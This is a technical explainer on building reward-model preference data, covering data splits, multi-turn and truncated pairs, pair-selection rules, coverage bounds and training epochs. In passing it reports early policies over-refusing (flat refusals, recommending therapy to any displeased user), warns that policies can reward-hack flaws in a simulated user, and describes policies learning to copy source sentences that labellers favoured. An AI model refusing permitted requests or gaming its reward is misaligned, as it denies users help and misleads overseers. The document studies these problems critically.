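Held-out accuracy can overstate how well a reward model will do on new conversations if comparisons from the same conversation appear in both the training and test sets. These comparisons share a worker, a topic and much of their text. For example, the prefix of the fourth comparison contains the winning replies from the first three. If the fourth comparison is in the training set and the first is in the test set, the model has trained on text that includes the test pair's winning reply, followed by the worker's reaction to it. The shared text cancels in the loss, but the model can still learn what this worker wanted on this topic.

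Splitting comparisons at random makes this overlap almost certain. With four comparisons per conversation and 5% of comparisons held out, the chance that a held-out comparison has at least one other from the same conversation in the training set is 1 − 0.05³, or 99.99%. Assigning each conversation entirely to the training set or the held-out set prevents this, much as the InstructGPT team did with users. Counting conversations also gives a more realistic sample size. Anthropic's first 44,000 helpfulness comparisons amount to roughly 11,000 conversations.

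### How the chosen reply shapes later turns

In Anthropic's interface, a worker's choice between replies supplied a label, and the chosen reply became part of the next prefix. Workers collecting helpfulness data continued from the better reply, so their conversations tended to improve. Workers collecting harmlessness data, a task known as red-teaming, continued from the more harmful reply, so their conversations tended to get worse.

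Anthropic deliberately continued red-teaming conversations with the more harmful of two replies at each turn, so that workers could explore how badly the models could behave. Language models tend to carry on in the same vein, so by the third turn both new candidates were likely to be poor. Comparing them showed what to avoid but not how best to respond, and Bai and colleagues concluded that, beyond the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful request might look like.

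A flat refusal was probably enough to score very well on red-teaming prompts, and many early policies gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The harmlessness scores of one such policy reached the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, where there were few examples to learn from, while its helpfulness scores stayed well within range. Bai and colleagues wanted a policy more like a hostage negotiator, which would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, but their data made this very difficult to learn.

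They partly corrected the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and advised others to have workers choose the better reply. In early trials, however, workers who were trying to provoke harmful behaviour found it confusing to pick the least harmful reply and often made mistakes.

However, the reply a rater chooses does not have to be the one that continues the conversation. An interface could ask for the better reply and then continue from the worse one, or from one picked at random. The reward model would then train on good replies that follow bad ones, which helpfulness data also lack if every conversation continues from the better reply.

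### Pairs that differ across several turns

In *MUSIC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that final-turn pairs give a reward model too little information about qualities that span a conversation, such as consistency. Paying people to compare long conversations is expensive, so they generated pairs automatically.

Their method takes a conversation from an existing dataset, cuts it off after a randomly chosen turn and makes two copies. A language model playing the user writes the next message in each copy. In one copy, a language model playing the assistant answers normally, and this becomes the chosen conversation. In the other, a hidden instruction tells the assistant to invent a request closely related to the user's but different in meaning, and to answer that request well. Only the answer goes into the conversation. The cycle repeats for up to five turns.

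In the dinner example, the user might ask for a dairy-free main course and get an excellent recipe for a gluten-free one. The rejected assistant writes fluently throughout but repeatedly fails to give the user what they asked for. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade team used much the same method for single replies.

Li and colleagues started from Skywork's 80,000-pair dataset, most of which is single-turn. They removed long conversations, which left about 73,000 original pairs, and added 31,000 synthetic ones. They then trained two reward models from Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, one on the remaining original pairs and the other on those plus the synthetic pairs.

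The main test used best-of-N sampling over three turns. A simulated user began with one of 1,000 prompts from Anthropic's data and from UltraInteract, a reasoning dataset. At each turn, a Gemma model wrote 2, 4 or 8 candidate replies, and the conversation continued from the reply the reward model scored highest. A language model then compared the finished conversations in pairs, judging each pair in both orders. On both sets of prompts, it more often chose the conversations guided by the reward model with synthetic training data, and their lead generally grew with the number of candidates.

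Single-turn accuracy, measured on RewardBench, rose from 85.7% to 87.2%. Most of the gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 78.6% to 82.5%. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 91.9% to 91.6%.

The main weakness of this experiment is that one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote both sides of the synthetic conversations, simulated the user in the test and judged the results. A reward model trained to favor Gemini's normal replies may have learned Gemini's preferences, which people might not share.

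It is also unclear how much of the gain came from spreading the differences over several turns. Both reward models trained for 2,500 steps of 64 pairs, so the baseline went through its smaller dataset 2.2 times and the other model through its larger one 1.5 times. Some of the gap could be due to this repetition. Li and colleagues did not train a third model on single-turn pairs made in the same way, and the improvement on single-turn reasoning suggests that such pairs might help too. Finally, at each turn of the best-of-N test, the reward models only had to choose between replies to the same prefix, which they can already learn to do from final-turn pairs.

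*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) goes further and trains the policy itself on preferences between whole conversations. It tests this with a teacher model that explains a topic to a simulated student. Nobody can write down a clear reward for good teaching, and a question to the student may help only several turns later. Raters usually compare two replies at one turn and estimate how each will affect the rest of the conversation. Comparing whole conversations lets them judge what actually happened instead. Someone still has to make that judgment, and in the paper's side-by-side evaluation a language model, Flan-T5 XL, did so in place of people.

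Final-turn pairs may be less limited than this work implies. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TURNWISE*, studied policies and trained no reward models, but their results are relevant. They first measured how much worse language models answer late in a conversation. Their benchmark places up to seven related exchanges before a self-contained request, and a judge compares the model's answer with the same model's answer to the request alone. If the earlier exchanges made no difference, the answer given after them would win half the time. It won 47.6% of comparisons for GPT-5.2, 40.2% for GPT-5 Chat and 38.9% for the open model Olmo 3 7B. Of the ten models tested, only Qwen 3 8B did better with the earlier exchanges, winning 53.2%.

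To make training data, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write user messages to go before an existing request. Some were paraphrases of the request and others were related questions. Because the original request still comes last, the existing pair of responses can keep its preference label. The team then applied direct preference optimisation to an early version of Olmo 3 7B. With single-turn preference data alone, the model won 35.0% of comparisons with its own single-turn answers. Adding 10,000 of the new conversations raised this to 41.2%.

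Only part of this gain came from the extra turns. In a related run that also used conversations between two language models, the win rate rose to 40.9%, but it still reached 38.9% when the team cut every added conversation to one turn. About two-thirds of that run's gain therefore came from adding more chat data of any length. These were single runs, so the exact split is uncertain. Even so, lengthening the prefixes of ordinary pairs takes much less effort than comparing whole conversations, so it would be worth trying first on reward models.

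### Unfinished replies

The compared texts can also be shorter than a full reply. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut both responses in every preference pair to their opening portion and kept the original labels. They trained small reward models on three datasets truncated this way and measured the models' accuracy on RewardBench.

| Share of each response kept | Skywork | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow |
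|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75.9% | 73.9% | 66.0% |
| 50% | 75.9% | 73.3% | 72.2% |
| 40% | 76.4% | 71.9% | 69.7% |
| 33% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 62.4% |
| 25% | 69.9% | 63.6% | 55.6% |

Reward models trained on only the first half of each response were almost as accurate as those trained on full responses, and on one dataset they were more accurate. Qi and colleagues infer that most of the information about which response is better lies near the beginning. Sometimes the first sentence is enough to tell, as when the question is whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger. On UltraFeedback's own test pairs, reward models trained on the first tenth of each response averaged about 70% accuracy, compared with 88% for full responses.

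Accuracy in individual categories shifted much more than the overall scores suggest. With the Skywork data, keeping 40% of each response lowered accuracy on ordinary chat from 80.7% to 70.4% and raised it on reasoning from 70.4% to 81.0%. RLHFlow's gain at 50% came almost entirely from reasoning, which rose from 59.8% to 83.7%. Smaller and more even changes would be expected if truncation had only removed uninformative text, so it probably changed which features the reward models relied on.

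Qi and colleagues warn that truncation may raise benchmark scores while moving models further from what people value. When the openings of responses determine most of the labels in a dataset, training on it does little to teach a reward model to penalise a response that starts well and ends badly, such as a program with an error in its last line.

Those reward models trained on partial responses and then scored complete ones. The reverse is riskier. Some developers leave a language model unchanged and use a reward model to steer it one token at a time, which means scoring text that is not finished. At each step, the method ranks the likely next tokens by

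log probability under the language model + β × reward model's score for the text so far,

where β sets how strongly the reward model steers. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that Bradley–Terry training on complete responses places no constraint on the scores of partial ones. They give the example of a reward model that scores every complete response correctly and every unfinished one as 0. It would fit the training data perfectly and give no guidance until the last token.

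Real networks do better than this worst case because some of what they learn from complete text carries over to partial text. In Rashid and colleagues' test on summarizing Reddit posts, plain sampling averaged a reward of −0.11, while ARGS, an existing method that steers generation with a reward model trained on complete responses, averaged 1.57. Both scores came from a separate reward model.

Rashid and colleagues improved on this by also training their reward model on partial responses. They cut both responses in a pair at the same point and gave the fragments the full pair's preference label. This version scored 2.06 when it always took the highest-ranked token, as ARGS does. Sampling among the top tokens raised the score to 2.36, close to the 2.41 of a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The benefit was less clear on Anthropic's dialogues, where the lead over the next-best method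 of this kind was smaller than the margin of error.

Inherited labels spare people from comparing unfinished texts, which they find hard. The labels may look dubious, since a bad answer can begin well. Rashid and colleagues show that when a reward model is trained on these labels, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the difference between two fragments' scores is the log odds that the complete response behind the first beats the one behind the second. A fragment's score therefore predicts how the response will turn out, based on how responses in the dataset usually continue. The prediction can be wrong for a policy that continues differently.

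A reward model trained only on finished conversations could give almost any score to a half-finished one, so a developer who wants a reliable score after every reply needs training pairs that stop at different turns.

### Labelling cost, credit and what users want

Final-turn pairs are popular largely because each label takes little extra reading when the worker is holding the conversation and has already read the prefix. Over four turns, that worker reads eight replies and produces four labels, while someone who compares two finished four-turn conversations reads eight replies and a second set of user messages to produce one label. Christiano and colleagues found the same trade-off with longer video clips.

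A single label for a conversation also does not show which reply decided it. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for managing a user's emotions, raises this problem for reinforcement learning with one reward at the end. It simulates a user whose emotional state and relationship with the assistant change after every reply, and uses those changes to reward each turn. This requires no extra judge, but the policy is then trained on a simulation's responses, and reward hacking can exploit any mistakes in how the simulation represents people.

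Asking people to rate every turn would avoid the simulation, but raters may not agree with each other. *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how language models support people in crisis, had clinicians label conversations turn by turn. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several raters), was about 0.03, almost no better than chance. On the same conversations, their agreement about the final reply was 0.64. The researchers withdrew their turn-by-turn analysis as a result. Crisis support may be an unusually hard case, and saying which turns went wrong differs from choosing between two replies.

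Final-turn pairs give more information for the money when a reader can see most of a reply's value immediately, as with a shopping list. Whole-conversation labels make more sense for tutoring or long advice, where the value of an early reply depends on what follows and a labeller who couldn't see the rest would have to guess.

Judging only the last reply can also miss how earlier replies affected the user. A user may act on bad advice from the second turn before the assistant corrects it, or may not need good advice repeated if it came early. *DistressBench* compared its usual rule, which grades the final reply, with one that credits anything the assistant got right at any turn. The looser rule counted another 13.5% of the criteria as met, and raw agreement with clinicians fell from 91.2% to 83.2%. But the clinicians were told to grade the final reply, so their agreement doesn't show which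 rule better reflects what a person in distress needs.

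## Choosing which responses to compare

A reward model has to extrapolate when it scores kinds of response that labellers didn't compare. Before labelling starts, the developer decides which models write the candidate responses, how random the sampling is, how many candidates to generate for each prompt and which of them to show the labeller. These choices determine which kinds of response the comparisons cover.

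### Where the candidates come from

The simplest source of responses to compare is the policy itself. The difference between two samples from one model depends on the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. At temperature T, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to one. A token that is twice as likely as another at T = 1 is therefore four times as likely at T = 0.5. Low temperatures give pairs with similar wording and quality, so the labeller has little reason to prefer one response. High temperatures give more varied pairs, but some of the differences are blunders that the finished policy would rarely make.

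Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 on human judgements, partly to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. They sampled four responses to each prompt from one model, at a temperature of 0.7 for the posts and 0.5 for the articles, and asked labellers to pick the best. With four responses instead of two, labellers compared more options for each prompt they read. But the choices were hard, and on the Reddit summaries two of the researchers picked the same response only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random picking.

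Drawing candidates from many models, as NVIDIA did with 17 for HelpSteer3, gives much more variety, but most of the responses do not resemble what the policy will write. Developers also have more pairs to choose from, because 30 responses to one prompt make 435 possible pairs, and most developers pay to label only one or a few of them.

### More prompts or more comparisons per prompt

Suppose a developer wants 36,000 preference pairs. Labellers could compare two responses to each of 36,000 prompts, or rank nine responses to each of 1,000 prompts, since a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

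A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs, but it contains less information than 36 separate comparisons because many of the pairs follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so one ranking carries at most log₂ 362,880, or about 18.5, bits, while 36 separate comparisons could carry 36 bits. But rankings take less work. A labeller can sort nine responses with about 19 comparisons after reading one prompt and nine responses, while 19 separate pairs would mean reading 19 prompts and 38 responses.

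The main cost of ranking is breadth, because 1,000 prompts cover fewer topics than 36,000. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, work out a similar trade-off for a different task, estimating a policy's average reward on a fixed computing budget. They find that the best number of responses per prompt is roughly

√[(extra cost of a new prompt ÷ cost of another response) × (variation within prompts ÷ variation between prompts)],

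or one if the formula gives less than one. They derive no rule for preference labels, but the same considerations plausibly apply. If a new prompt costs as much as another comparison, and results vary four times as much within prompts as between them, the formula gives two. If new prompts cost almost nothing extra, it gives one.

None of the experiments described here fixed the number of labels and varied the number of prompts, which would directly test the trade-off between more prompts and more labels per prompt. The closest evidence comes from *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), which reports results for reward models trained on one randomly chosen pair per prompt from four collections of prompts. Scores on RewardBench 2 rose by 27.8 points with UltraFeedback's roughly 60,000 prompts, 22.3 with Skywork's 80,000, 26.9 with both combined and 36.0 with 272,000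 prompts assembled for the open model Tulu 3. Adding Skywork's prompts to UltraFeedback's more than doubled the number of labels without improving the result. The source of the prompts therefore seems to matter at least as much as their number, but the number of labels grew with the number of prompts, so these results do not settle the trade-off.

Until someone runs that test, one comparison per prompt is a sensible default when prompts are short and plentiful. Comparing several responses per prompt makes more sense when labellers must first read a long conversation, or when good prompts are scarce because only specialists can write them.

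### Coverage

Coverage is how well the compared responses represent the responses that the reward model will later score. If the compared responses came from the starting policy, coverage is good when reinforcement learning begins and gets worse as training changes the policy, so the reward model increasingly has to extrapolate.

Tang and colleagues put a limit on the resulting error. With rewards on a scale from 0 to 1,

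error in the policy's average reward ≤ √(1 + χ²) × √(mean squared error on the comparison data).

The first square root, the coverage coefficient, measures how far the policy has moved away from the kinds of response labellers compared. The quantity 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, is the average over the comparison data of the squared ratio of each response's probability under the current policy to its probability in that data. If the policy still matches the data, every ratio is 1 and so is the coefficient. The second square root measures how wrong the reward model is on the kinds of response labellers compared.

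Suppose 1% of the responses in the comparison data end with a motivational slogan, and the reward model overrates these by 0.5 but scores everything else perfectly. Its root mean squared error is only 0.05, and its held-out accuracy would barely drop, because only about 2% of pairs contain a slogan. If training raises the share of the policy's responses with a slogan to 50%, the coverage coefficient becomes 5.0 and the limit on the error becomes 0.25. The actual error is also 0.25, since the reward model overrates half of the policy's responses by 0.5.

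Tang and colleagues also show that the coefficient is at most the product of two factors, one for changes in the prompts and one for changes in the responses to a given prompt. Collecting new responses to the old prompts doesn't help a reward model with prompts that weren't in the preference data.

The formula is more useful for explaining the danger than for predicting its size. The quantity 1 + χ² is at least e^KL, where KL is the policy's divergence from the distribution that supplied the comparisons. At 10 nats the coefficient is therefore at least e⁵, or about 148, so the formula gives no useful guarantee unless the reward model's typical error is below about 0.007. Real reward models often do much better than the formula guarantees because they generalise from related responses, which it does not account for. For example, Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to continue stories cheerfully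 and let it move 10 nats from its starting point. A reward model trained only on the starting policy's responses was good enough.

### Collecting comparisons as the policy changes

The obvious remedy for poor coverage is to collect on-policy data, meaning new comparisons between responses from the current policy or a recent version of it. Ziegler and colleagues tested this by collecting labels either all at once, on responses from the starting policy (offline), or throughout training (online). In the online runs, they retrained the reward model 19 times as labels came in.

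Online collection made no clear difference on the two style tasks, continuing a story cheerfully or with vivid description. When the online and offline policies were each trained with 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the offline policy's text 50% of the time on the first task and 48% on the second. Online collection seemed to matter more for summaries. When each policy was trained with 60,000 labels, labellers preferred the online policy's summaries for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. These were single training runs, and the noise was considerable. On the Reddit posts, labellers preferred a policy trained with 30,000 labels over the one trained with 60,000 in 60% of comparisons.

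Online collection was also hard to run. Labelling, reward model training and reinforcement learning all depended on one another, so a bug in one stopped all three. Scale AI, which supplied the labels, had to return them quickly, and by the time it identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. The summarising policies ended up copying whole sentences from the source. Labellers liked this, perhaps because copied sentences are easy to check. The researchers say the problem went unnoticed partly because quality control was difficult online. They recommended collecting labels in batches instead, training the reward model on each batch and freezing it while training the policy, then collecting the next batch from the new policy.

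Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did something close to this in 2022, updating their reward models and policies about once a week for five weeks. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so they showed workers responses from several versions of the policy at once. Workers clearly preferred the resulting policies to earlier ones, but the new policies had also benefited from about 20% more comparisons and better training settings.

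To rule out these explanations, the team ran a controlled test on helpfulness. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons from the base dataset, whose responses came from the initial model. They trained a second on the same number of comparisons, with about 15,000 each from the base, best-of-N and online data. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model with identical settings. Workers clearly preferred the policy trained against the second reward model.

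This is good evidence that the choice of responses can matter when the number of labels stays fixed. It does not show how much of the benefit came from the online data, since best-of-N responses made up another third of the mixture. The prompts used for reinforcement learning also differed, because the team took some of them from each set of comparisons. Bai and colleagues say their workers probably improved over the project, so the later comparisons may have had better labels as well as better responses.

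The newer comparisons were harder to predict. A reward model trained on all three kinds of data ranked 74% of held-out base pairs correctly, 70% of best-of-N pairs and 67% of online pairs. Bai and colleagues give three reasons why accuracy falls as responses improve: telling two good answers apart takes more skill than spotting a bad one, the dataset contains fewer very good answers to learn from, and two good answers tend to be closer in quality than two picked at random.

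Selection alone can nearly halve the average gap in quality between two responses. If quality follows a normal distribution, two random responses differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, but if each is the best of 16 as chosen by a perfect judge, they differ by only 0.61. Anthropic's drop in accuracy from 74% to 67% suggests a smaller effect. If every pair in a test set had the same score gap, and the reward model's probabilities were accurate, that drop would correspond to the gap shrinking by about a third, from 1.05 to 0.71. A smaller effect is expected when an imperfect reward model selects the responses.

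Lower accuracy on new data therefore doesn't indicate that the data are worse. The comparisons that Anthropic's reward model predicted least accurately were part of the mixture that produced the better policy. They cover the good responses that a policy produces late in training, which are rare in the base data.

### Choosing pairs from thirty models

Melikidze and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of ways to choose pairs. For each prompt, 30 open models each wrote a response at temperature 1.0. The models came from 12 families and had between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters. Each model received a randomly chosen instruction to emphasise helpfulness, truthfulness or honesty, which made the responses more varied.

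The pipeline then worked through the prompts in batches of 64. Twenty small networks each predicted a response's reward from the same frozen language model's representation of it. The average of their predictions served as the reward estimate, and the standard deviation served as the uncertainty. Adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the average gave an optimistic estimate for each response, and subtracting it gave a pessimistic one. A selection rule used these estimates to choose two responses, and a language model judged which was better. The networks then trained on the new labels and earlier ones before the next batch.

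The judge, Qwen 3 235B, rated each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the higher average won. The researchers compared nine rules:

- **Random** picks any two responses.
- **UltraFeedback** has the judge rate four random responses, then pairs the best with one of the other three.
- **MaxMin** has the judge rate all 30, then pairs the best with the worst.
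- **DeltaQwen** always pairs the response from Qwen 3 32B with the one from Qwen 3 0.6B, and labels the larger model's response as better without asking a judge.
- **InfoMax** picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, whatever the quality of the responses.
- **Double Thompson Sampling (DTS)** draws a plausible reward for each response from its uncertainty range and takes the highest, then repeats the draw to find a second response.
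- **MaxMinLCB** looks for the response with the best worst-case chance of beating any other, then pairs it with its most dangerous rival.
- **Double Reversed Thompson Sampling (DRTS)** works like DTS but takes the highest response from one draw and the lowest from another.
- **DeltaUCB** picks the pair in which one response would beat the other most decisively if the optimistic estimate held for the first and the pessimistic estimate for the second.

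DRTS and DeltaUCB are the researchers' own. Both look for a large difference in quality while asking the judge about only two responses.

To compare the resulting datasets, the team trained two models on each, both starting from the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. They tested an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model on RewardBench 2, and a policy trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO) on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and open-ended chat. The gains over the starting model on UltraFeedback's prompts are listed below, along with the quality gap, which is the average difference between the judge's ratings of the chosen and rejected responses.

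| Rule | Quality gap | Reward model gain (points) | DPO policy gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.0 | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.9 | 28.7 | 3.6 |
| MaxMin | 3.3 | 31.8 | 11.1 |
| DeltaQwen | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.7 |
| InfoMax | 0.5 | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| DTS | 0.3 | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.2 | 23.0 | 1.6 |
| DRTS | 2.8 | 31.2 | 12.7 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.6 | 33.9 | 12.0 |

The quality gap explains most of the differences among the DPO policies. The four rules with the widest gaps gained 11 to 14 points, and the other five gained less than 5. The chat benchmark inflates these averages, but even without it, random pairs gain less than half as much as DRTS pairs. Wide gaps also reduced the number of labels needed, as 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB produced better policies than 60,000 random pairs.

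Part of this advantage is specific to DPO. With IPO, a related method that also needs no reward model, training on random pairs gained 12.3 points, compared to 4.6 for DPO, but only when the datasets were large.

The reward models followed a different pattern. Those trained on InfoMax pairs did slightly better than those trained on random pairs, even though the quality gap within InfoMax pairs was half as large. DeltaQwen pairs had a wider gap, and reward models trained on them did far worse than any others. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the full original dataset, so the sixfold reduction in labels applies only to the tuned policies.

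The advantage of DRTS and DeltaUCB for reward models is also less certain than it appears in the table. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the process with five random seeds, reward models gained an average of 27.7 points with DRTS and 28.2 with DeltaUCB, about the same as the 27.8 points from a single run with random pairs. The tuned policies still gained an average of 11.4 points with DRTS and 10.1 with DeltaUCB, more than twice as much as with random pairs. The reward model results may be weaker partly because the team chose settings for the active rules by their scores on RewardBench 2, which they also used for the final comparison, while random selection had no such settings to tune.

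Selection rules may have a modest benefit on the other prompts. Averaged over all four collections, the reward model gained 32 points with DeltaUCB, 31 with DRTS and 28 with random pairs. But on Skywork's own prompts, no selection rule matched the original pairs, which Skywork had curated for reward models. The gain was 37.7 points with those pairs, compared with 32.5 with MaxMin and 26.2 with DeltaUCB.

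The label savings also don't account for everything the method needs. The frozen model underneath the 20 networks was a strong reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, so selection relied on preference data that others had already collected. A team in a specialist field might not have such a model. Writing 30 responses to every prompt also took about 600 GPU-hours, as much as judging all of them. A smaller pool of models could reduce this time. With DRTS and DPO, the five largest and five smallest models together did about as well as all 30, but the 15 largest alone did much worse. The team did not report the same test for reward models.

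### The Delta Learning Hypothesis

DeltaQwen is based on the Delta Learning Hypothesis, which Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025. Melikidze and colleagues describe it as the hypothesis that the difference in quality between two responses matters more for preference training than how good either response is. A developer can then pair responses from a large and a small model of the same family and assume the large model's response is better, without paying for labels. The developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, used this approach.

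Labeling a large model's response as chosen and a small model's as rejected could work for training a policy with DPO, which makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. If large models are usually more accurate and thorough than small ones, training on thousands of these pairs consistently moves the policy toward accuracy and thoroughness, even when neither model is better than the policy. Mistaken labels do limited harm as long as most labels are correct.

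A reward model must rank responses from sources it has not seen, including a policy that changes during training. If every chosen response comes from Qwen 3 32B and every rejected one from Qwen 3 0.6B, the reward model can fit the data perfectly by recognising which model wrote each response, which does not help it compare two responses from the same policy. Always labelling the large model's response as better also mislabels pairs where the small model was right and the large one wrong. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade team avoided the same shortcut by building pairs in which the weaker model's response was the better one.

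The results fit this explanation. DeltaQwen's reward models gained only 8.5 to 15.3 points across the four prompt collections, the smallest gain of the nine rules in every collection. The wide quality gap cannot be the whole cause, since MaxMin had twice the gap and produced some of the best reward models. MaxMin could draw either response from any of the 30 models, so authorship was a much weaker clue to the label. Melikidze and colleagues also attribute DeltaQwen's poor results to its lack of diversity. Wide gaps may still be a risk, because a reward model can memorise very easy pairs without learning much from them.

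This evidence is still indirect because DeltaQwen also skipped the judge, so it differed from the others in its labels as well as its responses. Having the judge relabel the DeltaQwen pairs would show how much of the failure comes from wrong labels. Generating the responses with several families of large and small models would show how much comes from relying on just two models.

### Seeking uncertain or close pairs

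Other researchers argue for nearly the opposite approach, using labels on pairs that are hard to judge. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, start with a fixed pool of pairs and try to predict the preferred response in each with as few labels as possible.

For each pair, their method estimates the score gap and a margin of error. If the whole range of plausible gaps lies above or below zero, the winner is already clear and another label would be wasted. Their simpler algorithm therefore labels the pair with the largest value of

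margin of error − size of the estimated gap.

Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 3.0 with a margin of error of 2.0, and another has a gap of 0.2 with a margin of 0.8. A method that picks the most uncertain estimate would label the first pair. This algorithm subtracts the gap from the margin, which gives −1.0 for the first pair and 0.6 for the second, so it labels the second, whose winner is still in doubt.

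In theory, the new algorithm can need far fewer labels than a method that reduces uncertainty evenly. Suppose 99 of 100 unrelated pairs have a true gap of 1 and the other has a gap of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the even method needs about 10,000 labels to determine the better response in every pair, because it labels all of them as often as the hardest one requires. The new algorithm needs about 200.

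Zhao and Jun tested the algorithm on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, training only a linear layer on top of a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Over 50 runs, it gave higher held-out accuracy than random selection and four established methods. They also used the resulting reward models to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models rated these responses higher on average than those chosen with any of the other methods, though some differences were within the margin of error.

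The algorithm's goal is open to question, however, because it treats every pair as equally worth getting right. A true gap in reward of 0.1 means that people prefer one response 52.5% of the time, and identifying that response improves a policy very little. Zhao and Jun leave open how improvements in a reward model affect the policy trained with it.

Choosing only close pairs can also work worse than choosing at random. In a test on synthetic data with 60 easy and 40 hard pairs, a standard method that always labels the pair with the smallest estimated gap settled far fewer pairs than random selection did. Most of its labels went to the hard pairs, which were all alike in one respect and so provided little information about anything else.

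### What could reconcile the findings

Part of the conflict comes from two meanings of "close". Two responses can be close in merit because they are nearly identical or because their different strengths balance out. In the linear reward model that Zhao and Jun analyse, the information from a label is p(1 − p) times the square of how much the responses differ in the features being tested, where p is the chance that the first response wins. Since p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even match and 0.045 for a score gap of 3, an even match gives over five times as much information if the features differ equally. But a label on two nearly identical responses gives almost no information, however uncertain the outcome.

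DTS and MaxMinLCB may have produced poor reward models because they mostly paired strong responses from recent large models. These responses probably resembled one another and gave the reward models little information about bad responses. InfoMax also chose pairs with small quality gaps, but often from smaller, erratic models, and its reward models did about as well as those trained on random pairs.

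Coverage also explains Anthropic's results. Its online comparisons paired strong responses too, but they made up only a third of the mixture, which also included base data with many weak responses. A policy trained against that reward model could improve across the whole range of quality, whereas DTS and MaxMinLCB supplied few responses below the top of that range.

The experiments also measured different things. Zhao and Jun tested mainly on pairs from the same dataset as the training pairs, where judging close cases correctly directly raises accuracy. Melikidze and colleagues tested on a separate benchmark, where breadth should matter more. Their tuned policies did not use the reward models, so the success of wide gaps with DPO is not evidence that wide gaps would help a policy trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model.

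To settle the question, researchers could take one pool of prompts and responses and vary two things independently: the size of the quality gap, and whether the pairs come from the same two models or from many. Every dataset would have the same number of labels, and several people would judge a sample of the pairs to separate real ties from careless answers. The researchers would then train a reward model on each dataset and a policy against each reward model, and ask people to compare the policies. If pairs with wide gaps from many models produced better policies early in training, and close on-policy pairs produced better ones later, each camp would be right about one stage. A developer could then start with varied, clearly different responses and move towards close comparisons from the current policy as it improves.

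## Overfitting during reward model training

After collecting comparisons, a developer must decide how many times to train the reward model on them. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's supervised model for 16 epochs but its reward model for only one. Training the reward model for more epochs quickly made it worse on held-out pairs, while changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference. Many developers have since treated one epoch as the rule for training reward models.

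### How well the one-epoch rule holds

Some recent teams have reached the same conclusion with larger models and newer data. NVIDIA's Wang and colleagues tried longer schedules when training the 72-billion-parameter reward model for Nemotron-Cascade, but a single epoch gave the best results. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on a language model, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when reward models were trained on the same data a second time.

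*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports on 25 reward models trained on different subsets of one preference dataset. Held-out loss and accuracy were best after one epoch and substantially worse in longer runs, while the training loss dropped sharply after each epoch. During the first epoch, every pair is new to the model, so the training loss measures how well it predicts unfamiliar labels. In the second epoch, the model sees pairs it has already trained on, and a sudden drop in the loss means it has memorised some of them.

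Part of the agreement comes from teams following earlier papers. *RLBFF* (2025) limited its Bradley–Terry models to one epoch because previous work had reported overfitting beyond that, but trained its generative reward models for three. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists six works that used one epoch and four that got strong results from two or more, with one work on both lists. It tried one, two and three epochs in its own training.

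### Grouping comparisons by prompt

A reward model can also train on the same text several times within one epoch. When InstructGPT's labellers ranked nine responses, each response appeared in eight of the 36 resulting comparisons. If the developer shuffles all the comparisons into one dataset, the model updates on each response up to eight times per epoch. Ouyang and colleagues found that this was enough to cause overfitting.

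They solved the problem by putting all the comparisons from a prompt into the same batch and averaging their losses. For a prompt with K ranked responses,

loss = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] × sum over all pairs of log σ(score of better response − score of worse response).

Each batch held 64 prompts and therefore up to 2,304 comparisons. Held-out loss and accuracy both improved greatly.

Grouping also saves computation. The reward model scores each response separately, so it only needs to process each of the nine responses once to calculate all 36 score gaps. Processing the 36 pairs separately would require scoring each response eight times, or 72 scorings in total.

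To see why grouping helps, suppose all nine responses start with the same score. Every comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down by the same amount, so the total push on a response depends on its wins minus its losses. This difference is +8 for the best response, +6 for the second best, 0 for the fifth and −8 for the worst. With grouping, one update moves the scores towards the labeller's order, and training continues with other prompts. With shuffled comparisons, the same nine texts recur across many updates, so the model can lower the loss by memorising which text usually wins, without learning what made it better.

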